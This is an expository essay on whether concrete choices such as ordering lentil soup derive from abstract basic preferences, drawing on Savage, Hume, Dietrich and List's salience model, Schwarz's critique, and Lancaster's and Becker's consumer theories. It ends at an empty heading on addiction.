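# Basic and derived preferences: whether concrete choices express more abstract desires

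## The question: from wanting a long life to choosing lunch

A preference is an agent's ranking of one thing above another. Economists, decision theorists and philosophers of action use preferences to explain choices. For example, a woman ordered the lentil soup instead of the burger because she preferred it. Often the explanation can go further. She preferred the soup because it is healthy, she cares about health because it prolongs life, and she wants to live long. David Hume described such chains of reasons in the eighteenth century.

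A basic preference does not depend on any of the agent's other preferences. She holds a derived preference because of another preference together with her beliefs, such as the belief that lentils are better for her than beef. Strohmaier and Messerli (2023), in an introduction to the philosophy of preference change, call basic preferences fundamental, while other writers contrast intrinsic with extrinsic preferences, or terminal with instrumental ones.

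The question is whether people's preferences between particular options depend on a smaller set of basic preferences, and whether those basic preferences are general desires, such as the desire for a long life. If so, someone who knows a person's general desires and beliefs should be able to predict much of what she orders for lunch, and new evidence about the health effects of lentils should change her order. If not, her desire for a long life may seem to explain her choice when something else caused it.

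### Options, outcomes and beliefs

People mostly want goods for what they can do with them. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Preferences* (2006), someone's preference between a batch of wood and a crate of bricks depends on whether she wants to keep warm, build a shelter or make a sculpture. Decision theorists build this dependence into their standard model by distinguishing an agent's options from their outcomes.

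The best-known version comes from the statistician Leonard Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954. A cook making an omelet has broken five good eggs into a bowl, and a sixth, which may be rotten, is still in its shell. The cook can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it, or throw it away. Breaking it into the bowl gives a six-egg omelet if the egg is good, but ruins the other five eggs if it is rotten. Using the saucer protects the omelet but leaves a saucer to wash. Savage calls the things the cook can do acts, the possible conditions of the egg states of the world, and the results consequences. An act is a function that assigns a consequence to each state. This report calls Savage's acts options and his consequences outcomes.

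An outcome can contain anything, and Savage mentions money, health, the approval of friends and the will of God. Buchak explains in *Decision Theory* that the description of an outcome should include everything the agent cares about. The states cover what the agent does not know. For example, a cook might not know whether one rotten egg spoils a whole omelet. Savage doubles the number of states, pairing each condition of the egg once with "a rotten egg spoils the omelet" and once with "it does not". A diner who does not know whether burgers shorten life is in the same position.

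The theorist gives each outcome a number, its utility, so that a preferred outcome gets a higher number. Each state gets a probability, which measures how confident the agent is that the world is that way. The expected utility of an option is the average utility of its possible outcomes, where each outcome counts in proportion to its probability. For an option f,

EU(f) = p(s₁) × u(f(s₁)) + p(s₂) × u(f(s₂)) + …

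where f(s₁) is the outcome that f has in state s₁. The agent prefers the option with the higher total.

The standard model already has two levels. LMU Munich's *Decision Theory, Lecture 1* distinguishes outcomes, which have non-instrumental value, from acts, which the agent chooses. The model uses preferences between outcomes to calculate preferences between acts.

### A lunch with numbers

Suppose the diner cares about how long she lives and how much she enjoys her lunches. Her utility is her expected years of life plus her enjoyment, with one unit of enjoyment counting as much as one year of life. She is choosing between lunch habits, since a single burger makes almost no difference. Savage's theory already covers this, because it treats the choice of a whole policy as one decision. The soup habit gives her 3 units of enjoyment and the burger habit 3.6. She expects to live 80 years with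 either habit, except that she believes with probability p that the burger habit shortens her life by two years.

| Option | Burgers cost 2 years (probability p) | Burgers cost nothing (probability 1 − p) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soup | 80 + 3 = 83 | 80 + 3 = 83 | 83 |
| Burger | 78 + 3.6 = 81.6 | 80 + 3.6 = 83.6 | 83.6 − 2p |

She prefers the burger when 83.6 − 2p is more than 83, so when p is below 0.3. At p = 0.1 the burger scores 83.4 and she orders it. Then she reads something convincing about processed meat, and p rises to 0.5. The burger now scores 82.6 and she orders the soup. Her preference between the lunches has reversed, although she values a year of life as much as before and would enjoy the burger just as much.

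Strohmaier and Messerli give the example of two lottery tickets. A person who has no preference between them will want the left-hand one as soon as she learns that it is the winner, because she already wanted a winning ticket.

But news can also change a basic preference directly. Strohmaier and Messerli imagine a sociable person who is so shocked by a letter about a death in the family that they lose their taste for company. This person has learnt nothing to suggest that parties are a worse means to anything. So if a choice changes after someone receives information, that is some evidence that the preference behind it was derived, but not proof.

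The diner could also switch lunches because her desires change. At p = 0.2, the burger wins by 83.2 to 83. If p stays the same but she comes to value each year of life twice as much, the soup wins by 163 to 162.8. Someone who sees only what she orders cannot tell whether her desires or her beliefs changed.

### What the two levels leave open

Derivation looks easy in the example because the utility function is given as a sum of two general goods, which Savage's scheme does not require. In that scheme, an outcome is a complete package, such as eighty years of life with soup at midday and everything else the diner cares about specified. She could rank such packages without having a separate ranking of longevity or enjoyment. Her preferences between packages are basic relative to her preferences between options, but they are not abstract.

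In *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, Thoma (2021) illustrates the same gap with a mug of coffee. We would ordinarily say that someone drinks from the mug because they want some coffee. The preference attributed to them in a decision model is a different want, for something far more detailed, such as coffee on a particular morning, with time to drink it and some left over for the flatmate.

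The modeller partly decides how far an outcome extends. Savage thought it ridiculous to expect anyone to plan a whole life in advance, and accepted that people have to use judgement to isolate small problems. In a small model of lunch, "ate something healthy" can be an outcome with its own utility. If the modeller extends the model over the rest of the diner's life, eating something healthy becomes a step towards something else, and its value depends on what she believes about diet. A preference can therefore be at the upper level of a model without being basic to the person.

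The direction of the arithmetic does not settle the order of explanation either. Savage wanted to determine what a person prefers from her decisions between acts, not from her answers to introspective questions. He proved that if her preferences between acts satisfy certain axioms, they fix her probabilities and, apart from the choice of scale and zero point, her utilities. The proof starts with preferences and derives utilities from them. Buchak describes a long disagreement over whether preferences define utility or are only the means of discovering it, and over whether utility corresponds to anything psychologically real, such as strength of desire. A theorist who treats utility as only a convenient summary of preferences cannot also treat it as their source.

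Some decision theorists do not use the two levels. In the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's theory, probability and utility both attach to propositions, and "I eat soup" and "I live past eighty" are both propositions. Whether a person's preference about soup derives from their preference about long life is a further fact about them that the formalism alone does not determine.

### What "derived from" can mean

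The phrase covers at least three different links between desires, and the soup chain mixes them.

One way a desire can derive from another is that a person wants something because she believes it will bring about something else she wants. The philosophers Church and Kazez (2009) each answered a reader who had asked whether most desires come from a small fundamental set. Church observes that people set an alarm to get to work, work to earn money, and spend the money on food, so most desires are bound to be derivative in this sense. The diner's desire for health is also derivative if she wants health only because she believes it will keep her alive.

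An agent may also prefer an option for a property it has. For example, she may like the soup because it is hot and tastes of cumin, not because of anything that eating it will lead to. Dietrich and List trace this idea to Philip Pettit in philosophy and, in consumer theory, to Kelvin Lancaster, who in 1966 made preferences over goods depend on the goods' characteristics. An option usually has many such properties, in different degrees, and the agent has to weigh them against one another. Someone who wants the soup because it is healthy usually wants it as a means. Although "healthy" looks like a property of the soup, a food counts as healthy because of what it does to people who eat it.

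The remaining link is between a general aim and a specific form of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Desire* (2009) gives the example of a man who is woken by a drunken reveller and wants to stop himself from yelling out of the window. If he is afraid of having rocks thrown at the glass, keeping quiet is a means of preventing that. If he wants to be a civil and tolerant person, keeping quiet is an instance of being civil, not a cause of it. The entry calls a desire of this second kind a "realizer desire". Similarly, having the soup may just be today's way of having a proper lunch.

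People can easily see this link where there is none. Kazez considers a sudden urge to eat raspberries, which need not serve any end at all. An observer can still group it with wanting chocolate, separately from wanting to see a friend, and call it an instance of a general type of desire, but any desire can be classified in some such way. The urge is derived only if the person wants raspberries because she has the general aim, and a craving may have no such basis. Kazez also suspects that a list of the general types would be long, and that many desires would fit several types or be hard to classify.

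Whether a desire is derived depends on what supports it now, not on where it came from. A child who wants food and affection may become an adult who wants to learn languages and listen to music. Church warns against assuming that the adult's goals are means to the child's, even if they developed from them.

A preference can rest on another one and also be held for its own sake. In the encyclopedia's example, a father wants his child to do well for the child's sake, and also because he would lose sleep otherwise. If the diner likes lentils, she may still prefer the soup, though less strongly, after learning that it does nothing for her health. People can also differ in which of two desires supports the other. Strohmaier and Messerli compare a believer who obeys God because she wants to do good, and thinks that God commands it, with one who does good because she wants to obey God. Both believers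 have the same two desires, so comparing how general the desires are would not show which one is basic for each believer.

### Abstract desires and desires about desires

People sometimes call a desire such as the one for a long life "higher-order", meaning only that it is more abstract than a desire for soup. In philosophy the phrase usually has another sense, which comes from Harry Frankfurt's 1971 article on free will. Course notes from Pomona College define a first-order desire as a desire to do something, and a second-order desire as a desire to have some first-order desire. A second-order volition is a desire that a particular first-order desire move one to act. Frankfurt's doctor wants to feel what addicted patients feel but does not want to take the drug, and so has a second-order desire without the volition. The unwilling addict wants the drug but also wants not to be moved by that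 desire.

By Frankfurt's definition, the wish for a long life is first-order, however abstract, because it is about living and not about desires. A diner who craves the burger and wishes the craving would go away has a second-order desire, and a rather concrete one. That desire need not be basic either. She probably wants to lose the craving because of what she thinks burgers will do to her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point about the man at the window, whose desire not to act on his urge to yell is typically a means to keeping the rocks away.

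### The claim in three parts

It is tempting to call the choice of soup a symptom of an abstract value. That description runs together three claims:

1. Some preferences are basic.
2. The basic preferences, together with beliefs, explain the rest.
3. The basic preferences are the abstract ones.

The second and third claims both depend on the first, but the first can be true without them. Someone might have a few basic preferences and many others that she picked up from habit and never connected with the basic ones. Savage's scheme, if read as a description of the mind, implies the first two claims but not the third, since its outcomes are complete and particular. A taste for raspberries, which is hardly abstract, can be basic. And a person may value health in the abstract, for its own sake, while most of her preferences about food don't derive from it.

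Evidence can also support one claim without bearing on another. If the diner changes her order because of news about processed meat, that supports the second claim, at least for her lunch. But it doesn't show whether she cares about longevity in general or dreads one illness that she watched a parent go through.

Four views give different answers:

- On the derivation view all three claims are true, and the preference for this soup over that burger follows from abstract basic preferences plus beliefs.
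- On the options-first view preferences between fully described options or outcomes come first, and "she values health" is a summary of many of them.
- On the no-fixed-base view no stable set of basic preferences underlies the rest.
- On the acquired-basics view desires that began as means, or that evolution built because they served some purpose, have become basic themselves, so a liking for burgers may rest on nothing further.

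## The view that concrete preferences derive from abstract ones

### Chains of reasons

Aristotle begins the *Nicomachean Ethics* with crafts that serve other crafts. Bridle-makers work for riders, and cavalry riders work for generals, who aim at victory. In the next chapter he argues that people must want something for itself, because if they chose everything for the sake of something else, their desire would be "empty and vain". He thought that this final end was happiness. But the argument does not show that there is only one such end, since a person can want several things for their own sake. She may order soup because she wants a long life and buy concert tickets because she wants to hear the music, without wanting either the long life or the music for the sake of anything else.

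In the first appendix to *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), Hume imagines asking a man why he exercises. The man answers that he wants to keep his health, and that he wants health because sickness is painful. He can give no reason for hating pain, because avoiding it is an ultimate end. He might also say that he needs health for his work, work for money, and money for pleasure, which is another ultimate end. Both ends are general, unlike a dread of one particular fever. Each step also depends on a belief, such as the belief that exercise prevents sickness.

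The Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright brought a similar distinction into the logic of preference in 1963. He called a preference extrinsic if the person has a reason for it, and intrinsic if not. One man prefers claret to hock because his doctor has told him that claret is better for his stomach. Another simply likes claret more. If a second doctor disagreed with the first, only the first man would have a reason to change his order. The second man's preference is basic, even though it is a concrete preference for one kind of wine over another.

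How people behave when they discover a mistake supports the view that they have general desires. The blog post *theorizing about desire* (2008) describes someone who mistakes a plastic apple for a real one and feels tempted to eat it. He may desire to eat that object, or he may desire a nice taste or nutrition and falsely believe that the object will provide it. Both descriptions explain why he reaches for the apple, but the second better explains why he stops once he notices the plastic. If he simply desired to eat that object, the desire would have to disappear, for no stated reason, when he learnt what it was made of.

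### Wanting an option for its properties

Hume's chain links means to ends, but people also choose options for their properties. Philip Pettit based an argument on this in a 1991 essay on decision theory and everyday psychology. Decision theory usually starts from a ranking of whole prospects. Pettit argues that this leaves out people's desires for properties, which lead them to the ranking and which they mention when asked to explain a choice.

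Each particular lunch happens only once, but properties such as warmth, saltiness and a low price recur from one lunch to another. A woman who has never eaten jackfruit stew can form a preference about it as soon as the waiter describes it. If she had only a list of preferences between dishes she already knew, she would have no basis for that preference.

Attachments to particular things are harder to explain on this view. A widow would probably refuse to exchange her wedding ring for a perfect copy. A defender of Pettit can answer that she prefers her ring for a property the copy lacks, that of being the one her husband gave her. But only one ring in the world has this property, so her preference for it is hardly abstract. If the theorist allows such properties, he can derive any preference from a preference for one, such as "being this very bowl of soup". Otherwise, he has to accept that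 some basic preferences are concrete.

### Desires in the background

Few people ask themselves Hume's questions before they choose, and the derivation view does not require them to. Pettit and Michael Smith argued in "Backgrounding Desire" (1990) that a desire can explain an act without figuring in the deliberation that led to it. Someone deciding whether to give to a famine appeal may think only about hungry people and what the money will buy. Her desire to relieve hunger can explain her gift even if she never thinks about having that desire or about satisfying it by donating.

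This view fits the theory of desire that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the most widely held, on which a desire is a disposition to act. On this theory, Nora desires tea if she is disposed to get herself some, and her pleasant thoughts about tea are side effects. A diner who thinks only about cumin may therefore still order lentil soup because she wants to be healthy. But then, if she finds no thought of health in her mind, that is no longer evidence against the explanation. Its defenders need another test, such as whether she would order something else if she stopped believing that lentils were good for her.

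Strohmaier and Messerli call a preference fundamental when no other preference grounds or justifies it, which clarifies what such a test has to detect. They treat preferences as mental states that cause choices. The diner's preference for health *grounds* her preference for soup if she prefers soup in virtue of that preference and her beliefs about lentils. Grounding is one-way and not causal. Her preference for health *justifies* her preference for soup if it makes that preference rational, given her beliefs.

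They expect grounding and justification to go together in a well-functioning mind, though they call this assumption optimistic. In one of their examples, someone's preference for David Bowie over the Bee Gees grounds her preference for studying mathematics over sociology, although nothing she believes connects the two. They regard this as a local breakdown of rationality. Anyone who explains choices by finding good reasons for them would misread this case, because they would find some respectable reason for studying mathematics and miss her preference for Bowie.

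### Dietrich and List's model

A person who cares about several properties has to trade them off, and the arguments so far do not explain how. *Where do preferences come from?* (Dietrich and List, 2010) gives a formal account. It leaves out uncertainty, so choosing an option amounts to choosing its outcome. A property is something that each option either has or lacks, such as being fat-free. Two different properties can belong to exactly the same options. For example, the candidates aged fifty or more in an election may be the same people as those with at least 25 years of political experience, and a voter may care about the experience but not the age.

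A person takes only some properties into account when she forms her preferences. Dietrich and List call these the motivationally salient properties, and they call the set of them, M, her motivational state. For example, someone who has had gallstones may start judging food by whether it is healthy and stop caring whether it tastes rich. Some sets of properties may not be possible states. Richard Titmuss's comparison of unpaid blood donors in Britain with paid donors in the United States suggested that people who think about the money may stop thinking about the good they are doing.

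The last ingredient is a weighing relation, which ranks combinations of properties. Let M(x) be the set of salient properties that option x has. In state M the person likes x at least as much as y exactly when the weighing relation ranks M(x) at least as high as M(y):

x ≽ y in state M if and only if M(x) ≥ M(y)

M can vary from one situation to the next, while the weighing relation stays fixed. According to Dietrich and List, this relation is what is stable about a person, rather than her preferences between options.

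One example has four cakes, each either sweet or plain and either healthy or unhealthy. Only sweetness and health can become salient, so there are four possible states, depending on which of these properties are salient.

| Salient properties | Preferences between the cakes |
|---|---|
| Sweetness and health | Sweet healthy, then plain healthy, then sweet unhealthy, then plain unhealthy |
| Sweetness only | Both sweet cakes tie, ahead of both plain cakes |
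| Health only | Both healthy cakes tie, ahead of both unhealthy cakes |
| Neither | All four cakes tie |

One weighing relation produces all four rows. It ranks {sweet, healthy} first, then {healthy}, then {sweet}, then the empty set.

In the choice between the plain healthy cake and the sweet unhealthy one, a person for whom both properties are salient compares {healthy} with {sweet} and takes the healthy cake. When only sweetness is salient, the plain cake has no salient properties, so she compares the empty set with {sweet} and takes the sweet cake. When only health is salient, she takes the healthy cake, and when neither is salient, she is indifferent. She knows throughout which cakes are healthy. Her preference reverses while her beliefs and the weighing relation stay the same, unlike the case of the diner who changed her order because reading about processed meat changed her beliefs.

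Dietrich and List (2013), in *A reason-based theory of rational choice*, mention several things that might make a property salient to a person, without choosing among them. She may only have to distinguish options by that property. For example, nobody prefers one state of the world to another because it contains an even number of grains of sand, since nobody sorts states of the world that way. Or she may have to understand the property vividly. A policy maker who knows in the abstract that a plan will lead to war, but has no real sense of what war involves, would not meet this condition. Or she may have to focus on the property, or use it as a rule of thumb.

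### What the theorems establish

Dietrich and List do not simply assume that a weighing relation exists. They derive it from two axioms about how preferences vary with motivational states:

- **Only salient properties motivate.** If two options have the same salient properties, the person is indifferent between them.
- **Properties that neither option has make no difference.** If further properties become salient, but neither of two options has any of them, her preference between those two options stays the same.

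If someone starts to care whether dinner comes with Bordeaux, the second axiom implies that his preference between two dinners without wine should not change. Dietrich and List consider an apparent counterexample. A man prefers McDonald's to an organic vegan restaurant that serves no alcohol. Thinking about Bordeaux puts him in a more refined frame of mind, and he now prefers the vegan restaurant. They answer that another property of the vegan restaurant, its sophisticated food, became salient along with the wine. This is plausible, but a theorist who can always add another salient property afterwards can protect the axiom from any counterexample.

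Their main theorem concerns people whose possible states are closed under intersection, meaning that if M₁ and M₂ are possible states, so is the state in which only the properties common to both are salient. For such a person, both axioms hold if and only if a single weighing relation generates her preferences in every state. The relation is unique, except for combinations she never has to compare.

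Dietrich and List use an example in abstract letters to show that the closure condition is necessary. The example can be restated with a café that sells a sweet healthy bun, a cheap healthy bun, and a third bun that is not sweet, cheap or healthy. A customer can attend to health and sweetness, to health and price, or to all three, but never to health alone.

When she considers health and sweetness, she prefers the cheap healthy bun to the third bun. Health is the only difference she considers, so {healthy} must rank above the empty set. When she considers health and price, she prefers the third bun to the sweet healthy one. Health is again the only difference, so {healthy} must rank below the empty set. When she considers all three properties, she is indifferent between all the buns. Her preferences satisfy both axioms (taking her other rankings as Dietrich and List specify them), but no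 single weighing relation fits them. If she could also consider health alone, her preferences would violate the axioms, because the two healthy buns would have to tie while one ranked above the third bun and the other below it.

So even someone who satisfies both axioms may have no stable ranking underlying her preferences. Whether she has one depends partly on the psychological question of which states of mind are possible for her.

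### Separability and adding up

In many everyday explanations a property counts the same way wherever it appears. If a person ranks healthy above sweet, she also ranks healthy and cheap above sweet and cheap. Dietrich and List call a weighing relation with this feature separable. Formally, for combinations S₁ and S₂, and any set T of properties that are in neither of them and compatible with both,

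S₁ ≥ S₂ if and only if S₁ ∪ T ≥ S₂ ∪ T

To get separability, they strengthen the second axiom so that a newly salient property must leave the preference between two options unchanged whenever both have it or both lack it. They also strengthen the closure condition, so that removing any properties from a possible state leaves another possible state. They prove that a separable weighing relation generates the person's preferences if and only if she satisfies the strengthened axiom and the axiom about salient properties.

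Dietrich and List do not defend the strengthened axiom in general, because properties can interact. Heat counts in favour of a cup of coffee and against a glass of lemonade, so the preferences of someone who cares about heat in this way do not follow from a simple desire for hot drinks. Philosophers have the same dispute about moral reasons. Generalists hold that a consideration always counts the same way, and particularists deny it. The dispute matters to the derivation view because, without separability, the basic preferences are between whole combinations of properties, and the more properties a combination includes, the more it resembles a concrete option, such as a particular lunch.

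In the simplest separable case, each property has a numerical weight, and an option's score is the sum of the weights of its salient properties. With a weight of 2 for health and 1 for sweetness, the four cakes score 3, 2, 1 and 0 when both properties are salient, which matches the table. Separability alone does not guarantee that such weights exist. In 1959 Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg constructed a separable ranking of the combinations of five items that no set of weights can reproduce.

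Decision analysts, who help people and organisations make hard choices, have long used sums of this kind. The standard treatment is Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa's *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976). In their additive model, an outcome with attributes x₁, x₂ and so on has the utility

u(x₁, x₂, …) = k₁u₁(x₁) + k₂u₂(x₂) + …

where each uᵢ scores one attribute and kᵢ is its weight. The formula is correct only if the person's preferences between gambles depend on her chances of getting each level of each attribute, and not on which levels come together.

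The diner who adds years of life to enjoyment of lunch satisfies this condition. Suppose one gamble gives her an even chance of 80 years with the tastier lunches (83.6) or 78 years with the duller ones (81). A second gives her an even chance of 80 years with the duller lunches (83) or 78 years with the tastier ones (81.6). Both gambles average 82.3, so she is indifferent between them. Someone who most wants to avoid a short life of dull lunches will prefer the second gamble, and no weighted sum can represent her preferences. Keeney and Raiffa give other formulas for such people, including one that multiplies attributes.

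Dietrich and List (2011), in *A Model of Non-Informational Preference Change*, extend the additive case to dimensions that come in degrees, such as how dry or how expensive a wine is. They assume that preferences vary continuously and that at least three dimensions can each produce a strict preference when salient alone. Under axioms close to those for the cakes, the utility of an option in a state S is then a sum over the salient dimensions:

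u_S(x) = Σ v_j(x_j), for every dimension j in S

The value functions v_j are the same in every state. Without the axioms, a theorist working with ten dimensions might need 1,024 utility functions, one for each set of salient dimensions. With them, ten functions are enough, and each needs only one input. This is about the most exact version so far of the claim that a few general desires lie behind many particular preferences. It holds for people who satisfy the axioms, and the proof does not show how many people do.

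### Whether the weighing relation is a preference

The theorems don't settle what the weighing relation is, because they hold on both a thin and a richer reading of it. On the thinnest reading that Dietrich and List offer, someone who ranks {healthy} above {sweet} is just disposed to prefer an option whose salient properties are {healthy} to one whose salient properties are {sweet}. Anyone who thinks that preferences between particular cakes come first can accept this, because the relation then merely summarises those preferences. On a richer reading, the relation consists of judgements about which combinations of properties are better, and these judgements underlie the preferences. The derivation view needs something like the richer reading.

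Dietrich and List also suggest treating the weighing relation as a preference between options as the person perceives them. Someone who perceives a caffè latte and a flat white as the same drink will be indifferent between them, but may prefer one once she can tell them apart. In the abstract of *Reason-Based Rationalization* (2014), Dietrich and List go further and call the person's attitude to properties her "fundamental preference relation". That version also covers properties of the choice situation, which matter when, for example, a guest would take a biscuit from a full plate but leaves the last one.

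If the weighing relation is a preference, it can be cyclic. In an example from Dietrich and List, a buyer chooses between a Hummer that is fast and big, a Beetle that is fast and environmentally friendly, and a hybrid that is big and environmentally friendly. She ranks speed above size when those two properties are salient, size above friendliness when those two are, and friendliness above speed when those two are. When all three are salient, she is indifferent between the cars. Her preferences between the cars are consistent in each state, but her rankings of the single properties form a cycle.

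The circle disappears if the dealer also sells cars with only one of the three properties and a car with none. When all three properties are salient to her, she has to rank these cars too, which fixes the ranking of the properties. Dietrich and List prove that the weighing relation can always be made complete and transitive if, for each possible combination of properties, some option has exactly that combination. Real menus rarely include every combination, so a person may choose sensibly from them for years without having any consistent ranking of health, taste and price.

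### Attention or information

In Savage's scheme, new information can change a person's preferences between options but not her preferences between outcomes. Dietrich and List argue that this scheme can't explain all the preference changes they discuss, even if we describe the outcomes in more detail and suppose that the person learns something about them. Learning usually rules possibilities out, so if it explained these changes, many of them would be permanent, but people switch back and forth as their situation changes. The explanation also requires the person to have given some probability beforehand to everything she later considers, so she could not have been unaware of any of it.

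Their other objection concerns planning. A man fighting an alcohol addiction stays out of a bar because he predicts that, once inside, the attractions of wine would become salient and reverse his preference against drinking. If he had one fixed ranking of outcomes and changed his choices only in response to news, he would have no such reversal to guard against. In their earlier paper on preference change, Dietrich and List add the example of a capitalist businessman who survives a plane crash and decides to devote his life to charity. He may have learnt something from the crash, but they find that alone an unsatisfactory explanation of his conversion.

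Dietrich and List apply the model to a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does. Two cooperators get 2 each and two defectors get 1 each, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. Each player ranks outcomes by the sum of the payoffs that are salient to her. A player who notices only her own payoff defects, since that gets her 3 rather than 2 if the other player cooperates and 1 rather than 0 if the other player defects. If the other player's payoff becomes salient too, she compares totals and cooperates, since that raises the total from 3 to 4 in the first case and from 2 to 3 in the second.

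Dietrich and List treat her new generosity as a change in what is salient, with the weighing relation held constant. But she would make the same choices if she had noticed both payoffs all along and had only now begun to give the other player's payoff any weight, in which case a basic preference would have changed. The businessman's conversion can also be described in either way, and deciding between them would require evidence about his attention as well as his choices.

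### Whether the model can explain anything

Dietrich and List argue that the model makes definite predictions once the theorist adds hypotheses about which states are possible, which observable situations bring about which states, and how the person weighs combinations of properties. Without such hypotheses, the freedom to adjust the salient properties might let the theorist fit any behaviour. They also show that a single hypothesis can be enough. If at most three properties are ever salient at once, a person in any one state can sort options into at most eight levels, because three yes-or-no properties have eight combinations. A diner who strictly ranked nine lunches in one state would refute the hypothesis. If her weighing relation is separable and the same properties stay salient, a diner who prefers one dish to another must still prefer it after the cook adds the same properties to both.

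The reply successfully answers the charge that the model has no content. A theorist can still respond to a failed prediction by keeping the model and giving up the added hypothesis, but Dietrich and List answer that scientists in other fields face the same choice. They do not set out to test the model in detail against rival accounts. Their paper on preference change also allows a second reading of the axioms, as rules for identifying salient dimensions correctly. On that reading, if a person is not indifferent between two wines that match on every supposedly salient dimension, the theorist must have overlooked a dimension. The axiom then cannot be false, so the derivation view can be tested only if the axiom is read as a psychological hypothesis.

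In *Dietrich and List on reasons*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz accepts that preferences can be derived from properties. He agrees that a preference for coffee over peppermint tea is intuitively not a basic fact about someone's psychology, and he describes the model as multi-attribute utility theory under a new name, with some added flexibility. He objects to the further claim that the salient properties are the person's reasons. Suppose someone prefers the coffee for its taste, and the café serves coffee in red cups and tea in blue ones. A theorist who treated cup colour as the only salient property would predict her choice correctly, even though the colour is not a reason for it.

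Swapping the cups would help, because if she still takes the coffee, colour was not what moved her. But Dietrich and List let the salient properties vary with the situation, and swapping the cups changes the situation, so a theorist could reply that taste became salient only after the swap. To rule this out, the theorist has to specify in advance which situations make which properties salient. Schwarz considers instead defining the salient properties as the person's reasons. That excludes the colour of the cups, but salience can then no longer be used to explain what a reason is. It also becomes unclear how salience relates to attention, which Dietrich and List use to explain shifts in preference.

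Schwarz's other example is a man carrying an umbrella because it is raining. The rain is a good reason to carry it, but he doesn't value rain. He values staying warm and dry, and perhaps having his hands free, which counts against the umbrella. In a full description of the outcomes, he is either dry with an awkward arm or wet with both hands free. He prefers the first because he stays dry, and it is raining in both. Schwarz concludes that people use the word "reason" both for what ultimately matters to them and for facts that indicate whether an option will promote it. In his view, Dietrich and List model only the first kind of reason.

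The same ambiguity affects the lentil soup. When the diner says that she ordered it because lentils are good for the heart, she is citing a fact about what the soup will do for her, comparable to the rain. She values staying well, or whatever she wants to stay well for. A weighing relation can rank the outcomes she cares about, but it does not include her beliefs about lentils. A preference for dishes made with lentils can look like one of her general values when it actually combines a belief about nutrition with a desire that has nothing to do with lentils.

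## The economists' version: stable tastes for health and other underlying goods

When beef becomes more expensive and a shopper buys lentils instead, economists attribute the switch to the price rather than to a change in her tastes. In the 1960s and 1970s, several economists extended this kind of explanation to behaviour with no obvious connection to prices, including addiction and even how long people live. Their account adds a budget to the derivation view. They assumed that people have lasting preferences for a few underlying goods, such as health, and that a preference for a particular food depends on how cheaply it supplies those goods.

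### Goods as bundles of characteristics

In older consumer theory a shopper's utility depends directly on how much soup, how many burgers and how much of everything else she buys. Kelvin Lancaster's *A New Approach to Consumer Theory*, which appeared in 1966 and again in a 1976 collection, gives her preferences over characteristics instead. Each good supplies several characteristics in fixed proportions, and her problem is to

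maximise U(z) subject to z = Bx, p · x ≤ k and x ≥ 0

Here x lists the quantities of goods she buys, p lists their prices, k is her budget, and z lists the total amounts of the characteristics. The entry bᵢⱼ in the table B is the amount of characteristic i in one unit of good j. Lancaster took B to be objective and the same for everyone, so only U represents a person's tastes. Like Dietrich and List's weighing relation, U ranks combinations of characteristics, but here the characteristics come in amounts.

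Suppose a diner cares about nourishment and flavour and has $100 a month for lunches. A portion of soup has 3 units of nourishment and 1 of flavour, a burger has 1 of nourishment and 3 of flavour, and a portion of stew has 2 of each. Soup and burgers cost $5 each.

| What $100 buys | Nourishment | Flavour |
|---|---|---|
| 20 soups | 60 | 20 |
| 20 burgers | 20 | 60 |
| 10 soups and 10 burgers | 40 | 40 |
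| 16 stews at $6.25 | 32 | 32 |
| 25 stews at $4 | 50 | 50 |

At $6.25, a mixture of soup and burgers gives more of both characteristics than stew for the same money, so nobody who wants more of both buys stew, however she weighs them. At $4, stew beats the mixture. A diner who alternated between soup and burgers now prefers stew, although U has not changed.

The same model shows how much she will pay for a food. Let πᵢ be the amount of money that one more unit of characteristic i is worth to her. For any food she buys,

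pⱼ = π₁b₁ⱼ + π₂b₂ⱼ

If she buys both soup and burgers at $5 each, a unit of each characteristic must be worth $1.25 to her. A portion of stew is then worth 2 × $1.25 + 2 × $1.25 = $5, even if she has never tasted it, and she will start to buy it when its price falls below that. Wierenga (1984), in *Empirical test of the Lancaster characteristics model*, connects this approach to the multi-attribute models of consumer researchers trained in behavioural science, who also treated a product as a bundle of features.

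### Producing health at home

A bag of lentils does little for anyone until somebody cooks it. Gary Becker brought time into consumer theory in a 1965 article, and *The New and Improved Consumer Behavior Theory* traces the wider approach to the workshop that Becker, his colleagues and his graduate students held at Columbia University, as well as to Lancaster. On this approach a household resembles a small factory. It combines lentils, an hour of cooking and some skill to produce what its members ultimately want, which Becker called commodities. Robert Michael and Becker published an exposition in 1973, and Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, state the model in a general form. The household maximises

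U(Z₁, …, Zₘ), where Zᵢ = fᵢ(Xᵢ, tᵢ, S, Yᵢ)

Each Zᵢ is a commodity, such as health. Xᵢ stands for the market goods that go into it, tᵢ for the time household members spend on it, S for their skills and education, and Yᵢ for any other inputs. Health has no market price because it isn't sold, but it has a shadow price, which is what the household gives up in goods and time to produce one more unit.

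Two people with the same tastes may choose differently between making soup and fetching a burger if they could earn different amounts in the time each takes. The soup needs $2 of ingredients and half an hour, while the burger costs $6 and takes twelve minutes. For someone who could earn $10 an hour in that time, the soup costs $7 including time, and the burger $8. For someone who could earn $40 an hour, the soup costs $22 and the burger $14. An observer who ignored the cost of time might conclude that the better-paid person cares less about health.

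Stigler and Becker wanted economists to look for differences like this one before appealing to tastes. Their thesis is that "tastes neither change capriciously nor differ importantly between people". They compare tastes to the Rocky Mountains, which are the same for everybody and will still be there next year. They say that nobody can prove the thesis directly, and that economists should judge it by how much it helps them explain. Economists can use a change in tastes to explain any behaviour, whereas a rise in a shadow price implies, by the law of demand, that people will want less of the commodity.

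In this theory, beliefs are inputs to production. In an example from Stigler and Becker, a person who doesn't know that some berries contain vitamin C won't eat them to prevent scurvy. Stigler and Becker treat advertising the same way. If a household gets g units of a commodity from each unit of a product, and the product costs p, then the commodity costs p/g per unit. If a diner believes that a $5 soup contains 2 units of health, she pays $2.50 per unit of health. If an advertisement persuades her that it contains 4, the price falls to $1.25, even if the advertisement is false. She may then buy more soup without wanting health any more than before.

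### Addiction, habit and fashion

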